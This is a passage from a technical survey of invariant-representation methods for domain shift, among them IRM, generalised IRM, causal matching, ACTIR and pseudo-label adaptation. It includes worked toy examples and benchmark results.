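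| Confounded descendant | U → X_inv → Y | Predicting a disease from tests that reflect both its causes and its effects | Y ⊥ E \| φ(X) |

The last column follows from the arrows, since the domain E acts only through U. In the anticausal family, U influences X_inv only by changing how many people are ill. Among people with the same diagnosis, X_inv depends on nothing that differs between domains, so p(x_inv|y) is fixed across domains, which is class-conditional invariance.

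In the confounded-outcome family, U does not influence X_inv, so p(x_inv) is fixed, but U influences the label directly. If book buyers are more cheerful than electronics buyers and click "helpful" more readily, the same text will get different labels in the two domains. Without further assumptions about how U acts, there may not be a single predictor that is optimal in both domains, even if φ is perfect.

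In the confounded-descendant family, U changes how often each value of X_inv occurs, but the label depends only on X_inv and noise, so p(y|x_inv) stays fixed. This is predictive invariance, so IRM's objective is the right one for this family.

The anticausal condition resembles the one for a recorded Z, with E in place of Z, but Veitch and colleagues call the resemblance essentially a coincidence. A clinic with sicker patients should get more positive predictions, so nobody wants predictions to stay the same when a patient population moves from one clinic to another. The domains are useful only because they indirectly reveal which parts of X depend on factors such as lighting.

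### Why a stable representation can still need a new predictor

Suppose φ is class-conditionally invariant. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease given φ(x) in domain e are

[p(φ(x)|y=1) / p(φ(x)|y=0)] × [pₑ(y=1) / pₑ(y=0)].

The first ratio is the same in every domain. The second is the ratio of ill to healthy people. If p(y) is fixed, the odds are fixed and predictive invariance follows, but if p(y) changes, the odds change wherever φ(x) leaves any doubt about the label. Veitch and colleagues accordingly assume a fixed p(y) when they prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor in the training domain is also the best in a new domain.

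Predictive invariance does not imply class-conditional invariance, even if p(y) is fixed. Suppose half the patients are ill at each of two clinics. At the first, the photographs are so blurred that φ(x) is always 0.5. At the second, φ(x) is 1 for every ill person and 0 for every healthy one. The probability of disease equals φ(x) at both clinics, so the same predictor is optimal at both. But the distribution of φ(x) among ill people is completely different at the two clinics.

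Under class-conditional invariance, a fixed predictor still has limited risk in a new domain. Its average loss within each class does not change, so its total risk is

Σ pₑ(y) r(y),

where r(y) is its average loss on class y. Suppose it is wrong for 30% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones. Its error rate is 20% if half the patients are ill and 12% if a tenth are, and it can never exceed 30%. It is no longer optimal in the second case, since calling everyone healthy would be wrong for only 10%.

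Wang and Veitch expect invariance to be useful in many anticausal tasks because they think large changes in p(y) are uncommon. But such changes do occur in some medical data, including the mammogram collections described earlier.

### Generalised IRM

If disease frequency varies, a class-conditionally invariant φ will normally fail IRM's requirement that one predictor w be optimal in every training domain. Wang and Veitch therefore propose generalised IRM, which gives each training example the weight p₀(y)/pₑ(y). Here p₀ is a fixed reference distribution of the labels, for example equal numbers in each class. The same w must now minimise

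Σ pₑ(x, y) [p₀(y)/pₑ(y)] ℓ(w(φ(x)), y)

in every domain e. Since pₑ(x, y) = pₑ(y) pₑ(x|y), the class frequency pₑ(y) cancels and leaves

Σ p₀(y) pₑ(x|y) ℓ(w(φ(x)), y).

This quantity depends on x only through φ(x). If φ(x) has the same distribution within each class in every domain, then any w has the same weighted risk in every domain, and the best w is also the same. So every class-conditionally invariant representation satisfies generalised IRM, whatever p₀ is. The converse does not hold, because domains can share an optimal predictor even when their class-conditional distributions of φ(x) differ.

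The weights are easier to obtain than those for label shift in transfer learning. They involve only the training domains, where the labels are available, so one can find pₑ(y) by counting labels.

### The two-bit experiment

Wang and Veitch tested both versions on a very small problem, adapted from a two-bit simplification of Coloured MNIST by Kamath and colleagues. The label and both features are each +1 or −1. X₁ plays the part of the digit's shape, and X₂ plays the part of its colour. In the anticausal version, each domain generates its data as follows:

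1. Set Y to −1 with a probability that differs between domains, and otherwise to +1.
2. Copy Y to X₁, but flip the sign with probability 0.25.
3. Copy Y to X₂, but flip the sign with a probability that differs between domains.

The last column of the table follows from these parameters by Bayes' rule.

| Domain | p(Y = −1) | Probability of flipping X₂ | p(Y = +1 \| X₁ = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
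| Training 2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Training 3 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Training 4 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Test | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

X₁ agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain, but p(Y | X₁) varies greatly between domains, so IRM's criterion does not favour it. When the classes are weighted equally, p(Y = +1 | X₁ = +1) is 0.75 in every domain, and X₁ satisfies the invariance requirement. X₂ still fails it, because p(Y = +1 | X₂ = +1) ranges from 0.80 to 0.95 across the training domains.

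The trained predictors output logits, which are the logarithms of the odds that Y = +1. A positive logit means that the predictor chooses +1. These are the results for IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, with and without the weights:

| Input | IRMv1 | Generalised IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ = +1, X₂ = +1 | 2.53 | 1.16 |
| X₁ = +1, X₂ = −1 | −0.93 | 1.08 |
| X₁ = −1, X₂ = +1 | −0.08 | −1.11 |
| X₁ = −1, X₂ = −1 | −3.19 | −1.03 |

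IRMv1 relies heavily on the unstable bit. With X₁ = +1, changing X₂ from +1 to −1 lowers the logit by about 3.5. In the generalised version, the same change shifts the logit by only 0.08, and all the logits are close in magnitude to log 3 (1.10), which corresponds to a probability of 75%. This predictor follows X₁ and reaches 75% accuracy in the test domain, the best an invariant predictor can achieve.

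Wang and Veitch don't report a test accuracy for IRMv1, but the signs of its logits are enough to calculate it. IRMv1 predicts +1 only if both bits are +1. In the test domain, this is correct for 0.75 × 0.1 = 7.5% of the examples with Y = +1 and 1 − 0.25 × 0.9 = 77.5% of those with Y = −1. The classes are equally common, so the accuracy is 42.5%. This figure depends on the sign of a logit that is only −0.08. If that logit had been slightly above zero, IRMv1 would have always predicted the value of X₂ and been correct for only 10% of the examples.

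### The same weights in a causal task

In the second version of the experiment, X₁ causes the label. In each domain, X₁ is −1 with the probability in the table's second column, and Y is then copied from X₁, with its sign flipped with probability 0.25. X₂ is still a copy of Y with the same flips as before. The class frequencies again differ between domains, but now because the distribution of X₁ differs.

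| Input | IRMv1 | Generalised IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ = +1, X₂ = +1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| X₁ = +1, X₂ = −1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| X₁ = −1, X₂ = +1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| X₁ = −1, X₂ = −1 | −1.1 | 0 |

This time IRMv1 finds the right predictor, and the generalised version gives even odds for every input. In the original data, p(Y = +1 | X₁ = +1) is 0.75 in all four training domains. Weighting the classes equally makes it range from 0.56 to 0.88, by the same kind of arithmetic as above. X₁ and Y agree in only 61% of the weighted data in the first two domains and 72% in the other two. The weights make a stable relationship look unstable, so the generalised version discards X₁ along with X₂.

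According to Wang and Veitch, people who use IRM routinely balance the classes first and often don't mention it. This balancing replaces one causal assumption with another. If a published comparison doesn't say whether the classes were balanced, readers will find it hard to know which version of IRM was tested.

The experiment also shows why Coloured MNIST could not establish which kind of invariance is right. When both classes are equally common in every domain, copying Y to X₁ with some flips produces the same joint distribution as copying X₁ to Y with the same flips. Both causal readings therefore fit the data, and IRM and its generalised version accept the same representations. Wang and Veitch describe Coloured MNIST as anticausal in their conclusion, although Arjovsky and colleagues generated its labels from the digits. If the class frequencies varied, we would need to know how the variation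 arose to choose the right invariance.

A two-bit example with one set of parameters can show that IRM fails in this way, but not how often it fails with real images. Wang and Veitch also chose a flip probability for X₁ at which IRMv1 has no other known problem.

### Balancing the unstable factor as well

Balancing the classes doesn't remove the association between the label and the unstable factor. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, show that it can even make the unstable factor less balanced. In their example, adapted to our setting, a quarter of patients are ill, and a new camera is used to photograph every ill patient and a third of the healthy ones. The share of photographs from the new camera rises from half to two thirds after the classes are balanced.

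If Z is recorded, one can instead weight each example by p(y)p(z)/p(y, z), which makes Y and Z independent. This joint balancing works in an anticausal task with a purely spurious association because X_inv is independent of Z within each class, so the weighting does not change p(x_inv|y).

Schrouff and colleagues tested this by training models to tell small handwritten digits from large ones. Each image had a strip of red or blue noise at the top, and its colour was strongly associated with the label in training. On images without this association, a model trained in the ordinary way reached 71.7% accuracy overall and 38.0% in the worst of the four combinations of label and colour. With joint balancing, these figures were 88.0% and 83.6%.

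Joint balancing was less successful when the label also affected the coloured strip, with zero accuracy in the worst group. It also did poorly when there was a second unstable factor that nobody had balanced, with 55.5% accuracy in the worst group.

In a causal task, joint balancing can do the same sort of damage as class weights. Suppose the quality of a review's writing is independent of its tone. Among helpful reviews, and among unhelpful ones, quality and tone are generally associated, because both help explain why readers did or didn't like the review. In the original data, these associations cancel out when averaged over the two groups. Changing the proportions of label and tone upsets the cancellation, so quality is now associated with tone. A penalty that makes predictions independent of tone will then remove information about quality.

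The experiments of Schrouff and colleagues on Amazon reviews are consistent with this. With a penalty of similar strength, models trained on the original data were more accurate across the test sets than models trained on jointly balanced data. They also cite a fall in accuracy from 65.8% with class balancing to 57.4% with joint balancing, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because each model was tested on data like its own training data and the class-balanced model could still benefit from the unstable factor. On data without the association, joint balancing did slightly better, at 58.3% against 55.8%.

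### Can one avoid choosing?

*Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) proves that no single independence condition suits every kind of shift. In the paper's graphs, the stable features cause the label, and an unstable attribute can be an effect of the label, share a cause with it, or be linked to it through data selection. Each relationship implies different conditions, so any method with one fixed condition fails on some dataset.

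Kaur and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost by choosing the wrong invariance. A model had to recognise the type of toy in photographs where the lighting depended on the type. Making its output independent of the lighting within each class and domain gave 85.4% accuracy on a new domain. Conditioning on the class alone gave 79.7%, conditioning on the domain alone gave 76.2%, and conditioning on neither gave 72.7%. The domain mattered because different domains contained different toys. These accuracies may be optimistic, since they tuned the models on data from the test distribution.

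Data can sometimes show which relationship holds, but only under restrictive assumptions, such as having a record of every unstable attribute. In general, someone has to supply this knowledge, though they don't need to specify a full causal graph.

The right condition may also have little effect if the training domains are too similar. In Kaur and colleagues' version of Coloured MNIST, matching φ(x) across domains within each class reached only 29.4% accuracy, about the same as ordinary training. Their own method, which used each digit's recorded colour to match across colours within each class, reached 70.4%. Matching across domains probably had little effect because the share of red digits in a class differs by only ten percentage points between the training domains. A representation that contains the colour therefore comes close to satisfying the condition across domains, even though it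 completely violates the condition across colours.

Data augmentation avoids the choice. If engineers can change only the lighting in a photograph, they can create X(z′) from X(z) and require φ to give the same result for both. Wang and Veitch prove that this recovers the best counterfactually invariant predictor in all three families, provided the alterations cover every value of Z and leave X_inv unchanged. These conditions are hard to meet when Z is unknown. An alteration that seems harmless can also change the label, for instance when a new colour turns a picture of one bird species into a picture of another.

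### How much does an independence condition guarantee?

The three independence conditions are necessary for counterfactual invariance in their respective families, but none is sufficient, because they constrain a predictor's outputs only across a population, while counterfactual invariance constrains its output for each input. Suppose a predictor outputs 1 when either the light was on or the photograph shows a left eye, but not both. If the choice of eye is random, the predictor outputs 1 for half the patients in each class, whether the light was on or off. Its output is therefore independent of the lighting given the label, but switching the light would change the output for every patient.

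Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often a predictor's output would change if Z changed. They also show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant function can use only inputs that Z does not affect. If Z is the lighting and it affects every pixel, the only such functions are constant.

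The second result is less damaging for images than it may sound, because "almost all" refers to a random choice among all possible models, and photographs have far more structure than a random model. For example, the pattern of blood vessels may be recoverable from a photograph whatever the lighting, in which case a function of that pattern is invariant even though every pixel changes. But this kind of structure is an assumption that an independence test cannot establish.

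A predictor can also satisfy the right condition and still be of little use. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where hair colour is associated with perceived gender. Penalising the network for depending on gender within each hair class reduced the gap in error rates between genders from 0.243 to 0.001, but accuracy in the worst group also fell, from 31.4% to 14.6% on average. Overall accuracy was 81.3%, so the gap probably closed because the network rarely classified anyone as blond.

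Finally, the choice of class-conditional invariance depends on the assumption that only the distribution of a hidden confounder changes. Wang and Veitch regard it as an open question how often real domain shifts have this kind of invariant structure. The screening programme mentioned earlier, which also catches tumours while they are small, does not fit their anticausal family, because the distribution of tumour size among ill people then differs between hospitals. A method that enforces class-conditional invariance may discard tumour size, even though it is a real effect of the disease.

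## How can stable factors be learned, and unstable ones kept for adapting?

When domains differ only in a hidden confounder, an anticausal task calls for a representation φ whose distribution within each class is the same in every domain. Some methods learn φ by comparing all the inputs of a class between domains, and others compare only inputs that show the same person or object. Both try to discard the unstable factors, but the colour of a stain can help predict the label at a particular hospital once it is known how colour relates to the label there. Two other methods therefore keep the unstable factors in a separate part of the model and adjust only that part in a new domain.

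### Matching whole classes

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) applied the adversarial training described earlier within each class, in what they call conditional invariant adversarial networks. For the tumour task, φ is trained to prevent a second network from predicting the hospital from φ(x), separately for patches with tumour and for healthy patches. If φ(x) carries no information about the hospital within either class, then p(φ(x)|y) is the same at every hospital. Other methods are designed to achieve the same result by comparing kernel embeddings or covariances of φ(x) between hospitals within each class.

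The result also depends on class frequencies. Li, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations*, point out that the joint distribution of φ(X) and Y is the same in every domain only if p(y) is too. The corresponding condition for the adversarial version is that the classes in the new domain are not severely unbalanced.

A more basic problem arises when the stable factor's distribution within a class changes between domains, as in the screening programme that catches tumours while they are small. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021) give a small example in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*. An input has two features, x₁ = c + a and x₂ = a. We can think of c as the density of a mass and a as the brightness that a scanner adds. The label is 1 exactly when c is at least 0. Within each class, c is uniform over the range in the table.

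| Domain | a | c in class 1 | c in class 0 | x₁ in class 1 | x₁ in class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

The distribution of x₁ within each class is identical in the two training domains, so φ(x) = x₁ is class-conditionally invariant. Predicting class 1 whenever x₁ is at least 1.5 classifies every training example correctly, but in the test domain this rule identifies only a quarter of the class 1 examples, and its accuracy is 62.5%. The representation x₁ − x₂ recovers c and predicts the class correctly in every domain, but its distribution within each class differs between the training domains, so a method that enforces class-conditional invariance cannot use it.

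For x₁ to pass, the change in the scanner has to cancel the change in density exactly, which would be a coincidence. But c is rejected whenever p(c|y) differs between the training domains. Mahajan and colleagues prove that the problem does not arise if p(c|y) is fixed, as it is in the anticausal family of Wang and Veitch.

Even then, training may not find the right φ. In a second test, the label had a simple linear relationship with one feature and a more complicated one with another, whose values fell into alternating slabs. The slab feature was equally reliable in both training domains. The linear feature had no noise in the first training domain, 10% noise in the second, and nothing but noise in the test domain. Ordinary training reached 57.6% accuracy in the test domain, and three class-conditional methods, including an adversarial one, reached between 55.9% and 64.7%. According to Mahajan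 and colleagues, a network probably learns the linear feature first because it is simpler, then keeps it because that feature can also be made to satisfy the class-conditional requirement. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when they instead required inputs from the same slab to have similar representations. That method used the slab of every training example, so the result shows how much the right comparison can help, but not that a method could find that comparison unaided.

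### Comparing pictures of the same object

The idea of comparing inputs that share their stable features goes back to Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*. They consider an anticausal task with unrecorded domains. The label affects the image through core features, whose distribution given the label is stable, and style features such as image quality, brightness or posture, which outside interventions can change. Which features count as style depends on the application. For example, being grey may or may not be considered essential to an elephant.

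In place of a domain label, the method uses an identifier for some of the images, such as the name of the person in a photograph. It groups images with the same label and the same identifier, and training minimises

average loss + λC, with C = (1/G) Σ Var(f(x) within group g),

where G is the number of groups and the sum runs over all of them. In their model, the core features depend only on the label and the identity, so they are the same for every image in a group. If the predictions within a group differ, style must be the reason. Penalising these differences makes the predictor less sensitive to style, even if nobody knows what the relevant style features are.

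Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove two results about this penalty. The first concerns logistic regression on images that depend linearly on style. With ordinary training, the worst-case loss is infinite if style can shift without limit. With a very large λ and enough grouped images, the worst-case loss approaches the lowest that any logistic regression model can achieve. The second result covers small shifts and a version of the penalty that uses the standard deviation of the loss. To a first approximation, λ should then equal the largest shift one wants to guard against, measured in standard deviations of the normal variation in style. A larger λ therefore protects against larger shifts, but usually lowers accuracy somewhat if no shift occurs.

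They trained a network to detect glasses in 20,000 images from the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs, after lowering the quality of the images with glasses. With ordinary training, the error was 2% on similar images and 65% when the images without glasses were the low-quality ones instead. With the penalty, using 5,000 grouped images, the first error rose to 13% and the second fell to 28%. Adding copies of images at different quality levels did not help ordinary training, since low quality still went together with glasses. The penalty worked better when it paired an image with such a copy than when it grouped different photographs of the same person, because only quality varied within a pair.

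In another experiment, a model learned to recognise a person's gender from training images in which mostly the men wore glasses. Grouping only 500 of about 17,000 images by identity reduced the error from 38.5% to 24.1% on a test set where only the women wore glasses. Penalising the variance within each class, without using identities, did not reduce the error. Photographs of different women also differ in their core features, so this penalty suppresses useful differences along with misleading ones.

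### Guessing which inputs belong together

Mahajan and colleagues extend this model to several recorded domains, and allow different domains to contain different objects even within a class. In their model, the object determines the stable features, so these features are independent of the domain given the object, but may depend on the domain given only the label. The penalty is therefore the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′), summed over all pairs of inputs that show the same object in different domains. In the scanner example, two scans of the same mass have the same c but different values of a, so the penalty is positive for the representation x₁ and zero for x₁ − x₂.

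However, two hospitals rarely scan the same patient. For this case Mahajan and colleagues propose MatchDG, which guesses the pairs:

1. Pair each input at random with one of the same class from another domain.
2. Train φ to make paired inputs more similar to each other than to inputs of other classes.
3. At regular intervals, replace each input's partner by its nearest neighbour in φ among the inputs of the same class from other domains.
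4. After φ has settled, pair the inputs one last time and train a classifier with the distance between partners as a penalty.

The second step uses a contrastive loss. For a pair x and x′ it is

−log [exp(s(x, x′)/τ) / (exp(s(x, x′)/τ) + Σ exp(s(x, x″)/τ))],

where s is the cosine similarity of two representations, the sum runs over inputs x″ of other classes, and τ is a positive constant. The loss is small when x is much more similar to x′ than to any x″. Classification is left until the fourth step so that it does not interfere with learning the pairs.

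The method assumes that inputs of the same class have more similar stable features than inputs of different classes, but the nearest neighbour within a class may still be the wrong partner. For example, two healthy patches could be neighbours because their stains are similar, and the penalty would then not help remove the stain from φ.

The true pairs are known for rotated handwritten digits, because every domain contains the same digits at a different angle. MatchDG found the true partner for 28.9% of the inputs, compared with 15.8% for nearest neighbours in an ordinary network. When the training images were rotated by 30 and 45 degrees and the test images by 0 and 90, MatchDG reached 69.7% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 59.7%, random pairs within a class 63.8%, and the true pairs 80.4%. MatchDG's guessed pairs therefore gave about half the improvement over ordinary training that the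 true pairs gave.

The results on chest X-rays were mixed. The task was to detect pneumonia in images from three sources. Mahajan and colleagues created an unstable feature by shifting all images without pneumonia downwards in the training sources.

| Method | RSNA | CheXpert | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.1% | 60.9% | 53.4% |
| IRM | 57.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |
| MatchDG | 58.2% | 59.0% | 53.2% |
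| MatchDG with altered copies | 64.3% | 60.6% | 57.6% |
| ERM trained on the test source | 73.8% | 66.5% | 59.9% |

MatchDG was less accurate than ERM on two of the three sources. The version in the fourth row, which also uses pairs of an image and an altered copy of it, was clearly more accurate than ERM on two sources and about as accurate on the third. The most reliable pairs seem to be those that engineers make, but these can only protect against changes that the engineers know how to imitate.

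### A predictor in two parts

Even a perfect stable predictor may be far from the best one at a given hospital, because it ignores everything the unstable factors reveal there. In *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, Jiang and Veitch therefore train a predictor with one part that never changes and one that engineers can adjust with a few labelled examples. They call the method ACTIR, for anti-causal transportable and invariant representation. In domain e, its output is

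fₑ(x) = g(x) + Mₑ h(x).

The output is a logit, as before. The function g should depend only on X_inv, the part of the input that the unstable factor Z does not affect, and h should depend only on the part that Z does affect. Both functions are the same in every domain, so only the linear map Mₑ differs, and estimating it takes few examples.

Their synthetic example shows why this form is suitable. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The stable bit x₁ equals the label 75% of the time in every domain. The unstable bit x₂ equals it 95% of the time in the first training domain and 70% in the second, but only 10% in the test domain. The two bits are independent given the label, so by Bayes' rule the odds from each bit multiply and their logarithms add. The best predictor in each domain is therefore a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, where a bit that equals the label with probability r has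 weight log(r/(1 − r)).

| Domain | How often x₂ is right | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 95% | 1.10 | 2.94 |
| Training 2 | 70% | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Validation | 60% | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Test | 10% | 1.10 | −2.20 |

The first weight never changes, so g(x) = 1.10x₁ and h(x) = x₂, and the last column gives Mₑ. On its own, g is right 75% of the time. In the test domain, the best predictor always chooses the opposite of x₂, because the weight on x₂ is larger in size (2.20) than the weight on x₁ (1.10), and it is right 90% of the time. ERM also relies on x₂, which matches the label in 82.5% of the pooled training data, but it uses x₂ in the wrong direction for the test domain and is right only 10% of the time there.

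### How ACTIR separates the two parts

The method has no labels for which features are stable and no data on Z, so it relies on a consequence of the causal model. If g depends only on the part of the input that Z does not affect, and h only on the part that Z does affect, then g(X) and h(X) are independent given Y. This assumes that the stable part does not influence the unstable part. For instance, one must be able to change the object in a photograph without changing the background.

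Conditional independence is hard to test, so ACTIR penalises the size of

C(g, h) = E[g(X) (h(X) − E[h(X)|Y])].

This is the covariance of g and h within a class, averaged over the classes. It is zero if g and h are independent given Y, but it can also be zero when they are not. For example, g and h might have a covariance of 0.2 among ill people and −0.2 among healthy ones, which averages to zero if the classes are equally common.

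Conditional independence given Y is necessary for the correct separation, but even when it truly holds, it is not sufficient. In the synthetic example, g could depend on x₂ and h on x₁, and they would still be independent given Y. This swap is ruled out because g has to be the same in both training domains, whereas the best weight of x₂ is 2.94 in one and 0.85 in the other. If x₂ had been right 95% of the time in both, the swapped version would have fitted equally well, and its g would have had the lower training error. Jiang and Veitch acknowledge that nothing guarantees the correct separation, and leave formal guarantees to future work.

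The full training problem has two levels, like that of IRM. ACTIR looks for the g and h that minimise

Σ [γ Rₑ(g + Mₑh) + (1 − γ) Rₑ(g)],

where the sum runs over the training domains, subject to the condition that each Mₑ minimises

Rₑ(g + Mh) + λ |C(g, Mh)|

over all linear maps M. The first term of the sum rewards accurate predictions after adjustment, the second rewards accurate predictions by g alone, and γ, between 0 and 1, balances the two. The condition means that Mₑ must be the best adjustment for its domain, apart from the penalty for dependence.

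Re-solving the inner problem after every change to g and h would be too slow, so ACTIR replaces the condition with a gradient penalty, as IRMv1 does. The penalty for each domain is a constant times the squared length of the inner objective's gradient with respect to Mₑ. Training adds these penalties to the sum above and minimises the total over g, h and all the Mₑ together.

In practice, g and h share a network φ. A few of its outputs serve as g, and each domain has its own linear map on φ for the adjustment. In a new domain, engineers keep φ fixed and fit only the linear map, using a few labelled examples.

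### What ACTIR achieved

Jiang and Veitch compared ACTIR with ERM, IRM and MAML, which trains a network to learn new tasks from a few examples. They measured accuracy in the test domain, first without any data from that domain and then after adjusting each model's last layer with ten labelled examples.

| Method | Synthetic, before | Synthetic, after | Coloured MNIST, before | Coloured MNIST, after |
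|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 11.6% | 28.2% | 27.3% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 74.3% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| MAML | 17.1% | 44.0% | 22.2% | 75.0% |
| ACTIR | 74.8% | 89.3% | 70.3% | 85.3% |

On the synthetic data, IRM and ACTIR were equally accurate before the adjustment. Adjusting them with ten labels raised ACTIR's accuracy almost to the maximum of 90% but left IRM's unchanged, as expected if IRM had removed x₂ from its representation. ERM also failed to adapt, but it must have kept x₂, because it used x₂ to predict. It may have failed because the adjustment was limited to 20 small steps, too few to reverse a large weight, so its result is weak evidence that its representation was unsuitable.

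Results on Coloured MNIST were similar, and the network appears to have separated the stable factors from the unstable ones. The two outputs used for g had the same distribution for red and green digits, while at least one of the others changed strongly with colour.

But the validation domain made the Coloured MNIST task easier. The colour agreed with the label for 95% and 70% of the images in the training domains, 20% in the validation domain and 10% in the test domain. Jiang and Veitch chose each method's settings by its accuracy in the validation domain. An engineer who has seen that domain already knows that the relationship between colour and label can reverse. This objection applies less to the synthetic result, since x₂ was still right 60% of the time in the validation domain. But choosing settings by validation accuracy still favoured predictors based on x₁, which was right 75% of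 the time.

On Camelyon17, ACTIR classified 77.7% of the patches from the test hospital correctly before any adjustment, compared with 70.8% for ERM and 71.6% for IRM. It also gained more than the others from small labelled samples. However, in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a learning rate ten times smaller and stopped training early. ERM and IRM then both reached 90.2%, a much larger gain than ACTIR's original lead over either. ACTIR might have improved as well, but they found it difficult to tune and reported only its original figure, so it is unknown whether ACTIR has any advantage on this dataset.

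PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and each style serves in turn as the test domain. ACTIR was more accurate than ERM on paintings (82.6% against 79.3%), cartoons (76.6% against 74.3%) and photographs (94.2% against 93.0%), but less accurate on sketches (62.1% against 65.4%). Jiang and Veitch suspect that the training domains were not varied enough when sketches were the test domain. Paintings, cartoons and photographs all contain colour and sketches do not, so the training data gave no sign that colour could be missing.

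The classes were balanced in all these experiments, so Jiang and Veitch also tested ACTIR on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs with different class frequencies. ACTIR was 2.4 and 1.5 points ahead of ERM on two collections and 0.1 to 0.2 points behind on the other two. Unbalanced classes did not make ACTIR fail, but its gains were small.

ACTIR performed poorly on artificial data in which the stable bit caused the label and also influenced the unstable bit, making the two bits dependent given the label. Its accuracy in the test domain was 43.5%, compared with 69.6% for IRM. Ten labelled examples raised ACTIR's accuracy to 64.2%. Choosing ACTIR over IRM is therefore risky when it is unclear whether the label causes the features.

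### Adapting without any labels

A hospital may be unable to supply even ten diagnoses, but Eastwood and colleagues show that unlabelled inputs can be enough for adapting. The stable predictor provides provisional labels, called pseudo-labels, in the new domain, and a second classifier learns to predict these from the unstable features. Many pseudo-labels are wrong, but under suitable conditions one can work out how the errors distort the second classifier and correct for them.

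Let x_s and x_u be the stable and unstable features. For each patient, the stable predictor gives the probability p(y=1|x_s), and the pseudo-label ŷ is 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. Let a be the share of ill people with pseudo-label 1, and b the share of healthy people with it. If x_s and x_u are independent given the label, these shares are the same for every value of x_u, so

p(ŷ=1|x_u) = a p(y=1|x_u) + b (1 − p(y=1|x_u)),

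and therefore

p(y=1|x_u) = (p(ŷ=1|x_u) − b)/(a − b).

This has the same form as the earlier estimate of disease frequency under label shift, q = (r − b)/(a − b), but is applied separately to each value of x_u. One can calculate a and b from the stable predictor's own probabilities. For instance, a is the average of the squared probabilities divided by the average probability.

In the synthetic example, the stable predictor gives a probability of 0.75 to half the inputs and 0.25 to the other half, so a = 0.3125/0.5 = 0.625 and, similarly, b = 0.375. In the test domain, only 10% of the inputs with x₂ = +1 have the label +1. Among the pseudo-labels, this share is 0.625 × 0.1 + 0.375 × 0.9 = 0.40. The correction recovers the true value, (0.40 − 0.375)/(0.625 − 0.375) = 0.1.

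The last step combines the two predictions by adding their logits and subtracting the logit of p(y), so that the class frequencies do not count twice. Here p(y) is one half, so its logit is zero. The corrected probability of 0.1 gives x₂ a weight of −2.20, as in the earlier table, and the combined predictor is right 90% of the time. Without the correction, the probability would be 0.40 and the weight −0.41. The unstable bit could then never change the prediction made from the stable one, and accuracy would stay at 75%.

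A stable predictor only slightly better than chance is sufficient in principle, given enough unlabelled inputs. But a − b is then close to zero, so dividing by it greatly magnifies any sampling error.

### When do the pseudo-labels work?

Eastwood and colleagues prove that the combined predictor approaches the best possible one for the new domain as the number of unlabelled inputs grows. They assume that p(y|x_s) is the same in the new domain, that x_s carries some information about the label there, and that x_s and x_u are independent given the label within each domain.

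The independence condition is essential. Suppose x_s and x_u are independent random bits. In one case, the label is 1 only when both bits are 1. In another, it is 1 only when x_s is 1 and x_u is 0. The label has the same relationship to x_s in both cases, and the inputs have the same distribution. But x_u = 1 makes a label of 1 more likely in the first case and impossible in the second, so no amount of unlabelled data could show how to use x_u.

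The first condition, predictive invariance, generally fails in an anticausal task when the disease becomes more or less common. The stable predictor's probabilities are then wrong, and so are the a and b calculated from them. The label-shift methods described earlier could correct the probabilities first, but the published algorithm does not include this step.

Eastwood and colleagues learn the features with an algorithm called Stable Feature Boosting (SFB). It trains a stable predictor together with an adjustable one for each training domain. It uses IRM's penalty to enforce stability and ACTIR's covariance penalty to keep the two sets of features independent given the label. It then calibrates the stable predictor, because the correction works only if that predictor's probabilities are accurate. SFB does not require the label to cause the features, since one can replace IRM's penalty with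 any other that suits the task.

On the synthetic data, SFB's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.2% after it adapted to unlabelled inputs from the test domain, matching what ACTIR achieved with ten labels. On the data where ACTIR had failed, SFB reached 88.6%, although the independence condition was violated there too. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may have been mild in the test domain, or that a weaker condition may be enough.

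On Coloured MNIST, adapting raised SFB's accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, compared with 89.9% for a model trained on labelled images from the test domain. In further runs without the correction or calibration, accuracy after adapting was 78.0%. The correction raised it to 83.4%, calibration to 84.9%, and repeating the procedure five times, with the combined predictor supplying new pseudo-labels, to 88.7%. The absolute figures may be too high because the training settings came from labelled test-domain data, which Eastwood and colleagues call far from ideal but hard to avoid on this dataset.

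The experiments also show why the pseudo-labels should come from a stable predictor. When colour always indicated the wrong label in the test domain, ERM classified 7.6% of the images correctly, and none after retraining all its layers on its own pseudo-labels. SFB reached 98.9% accuracy in this domain. When colour carried no information about the label, adapting could not help SFB, and its accuracy of 69.2% was slightly below IRM's 69.9%.

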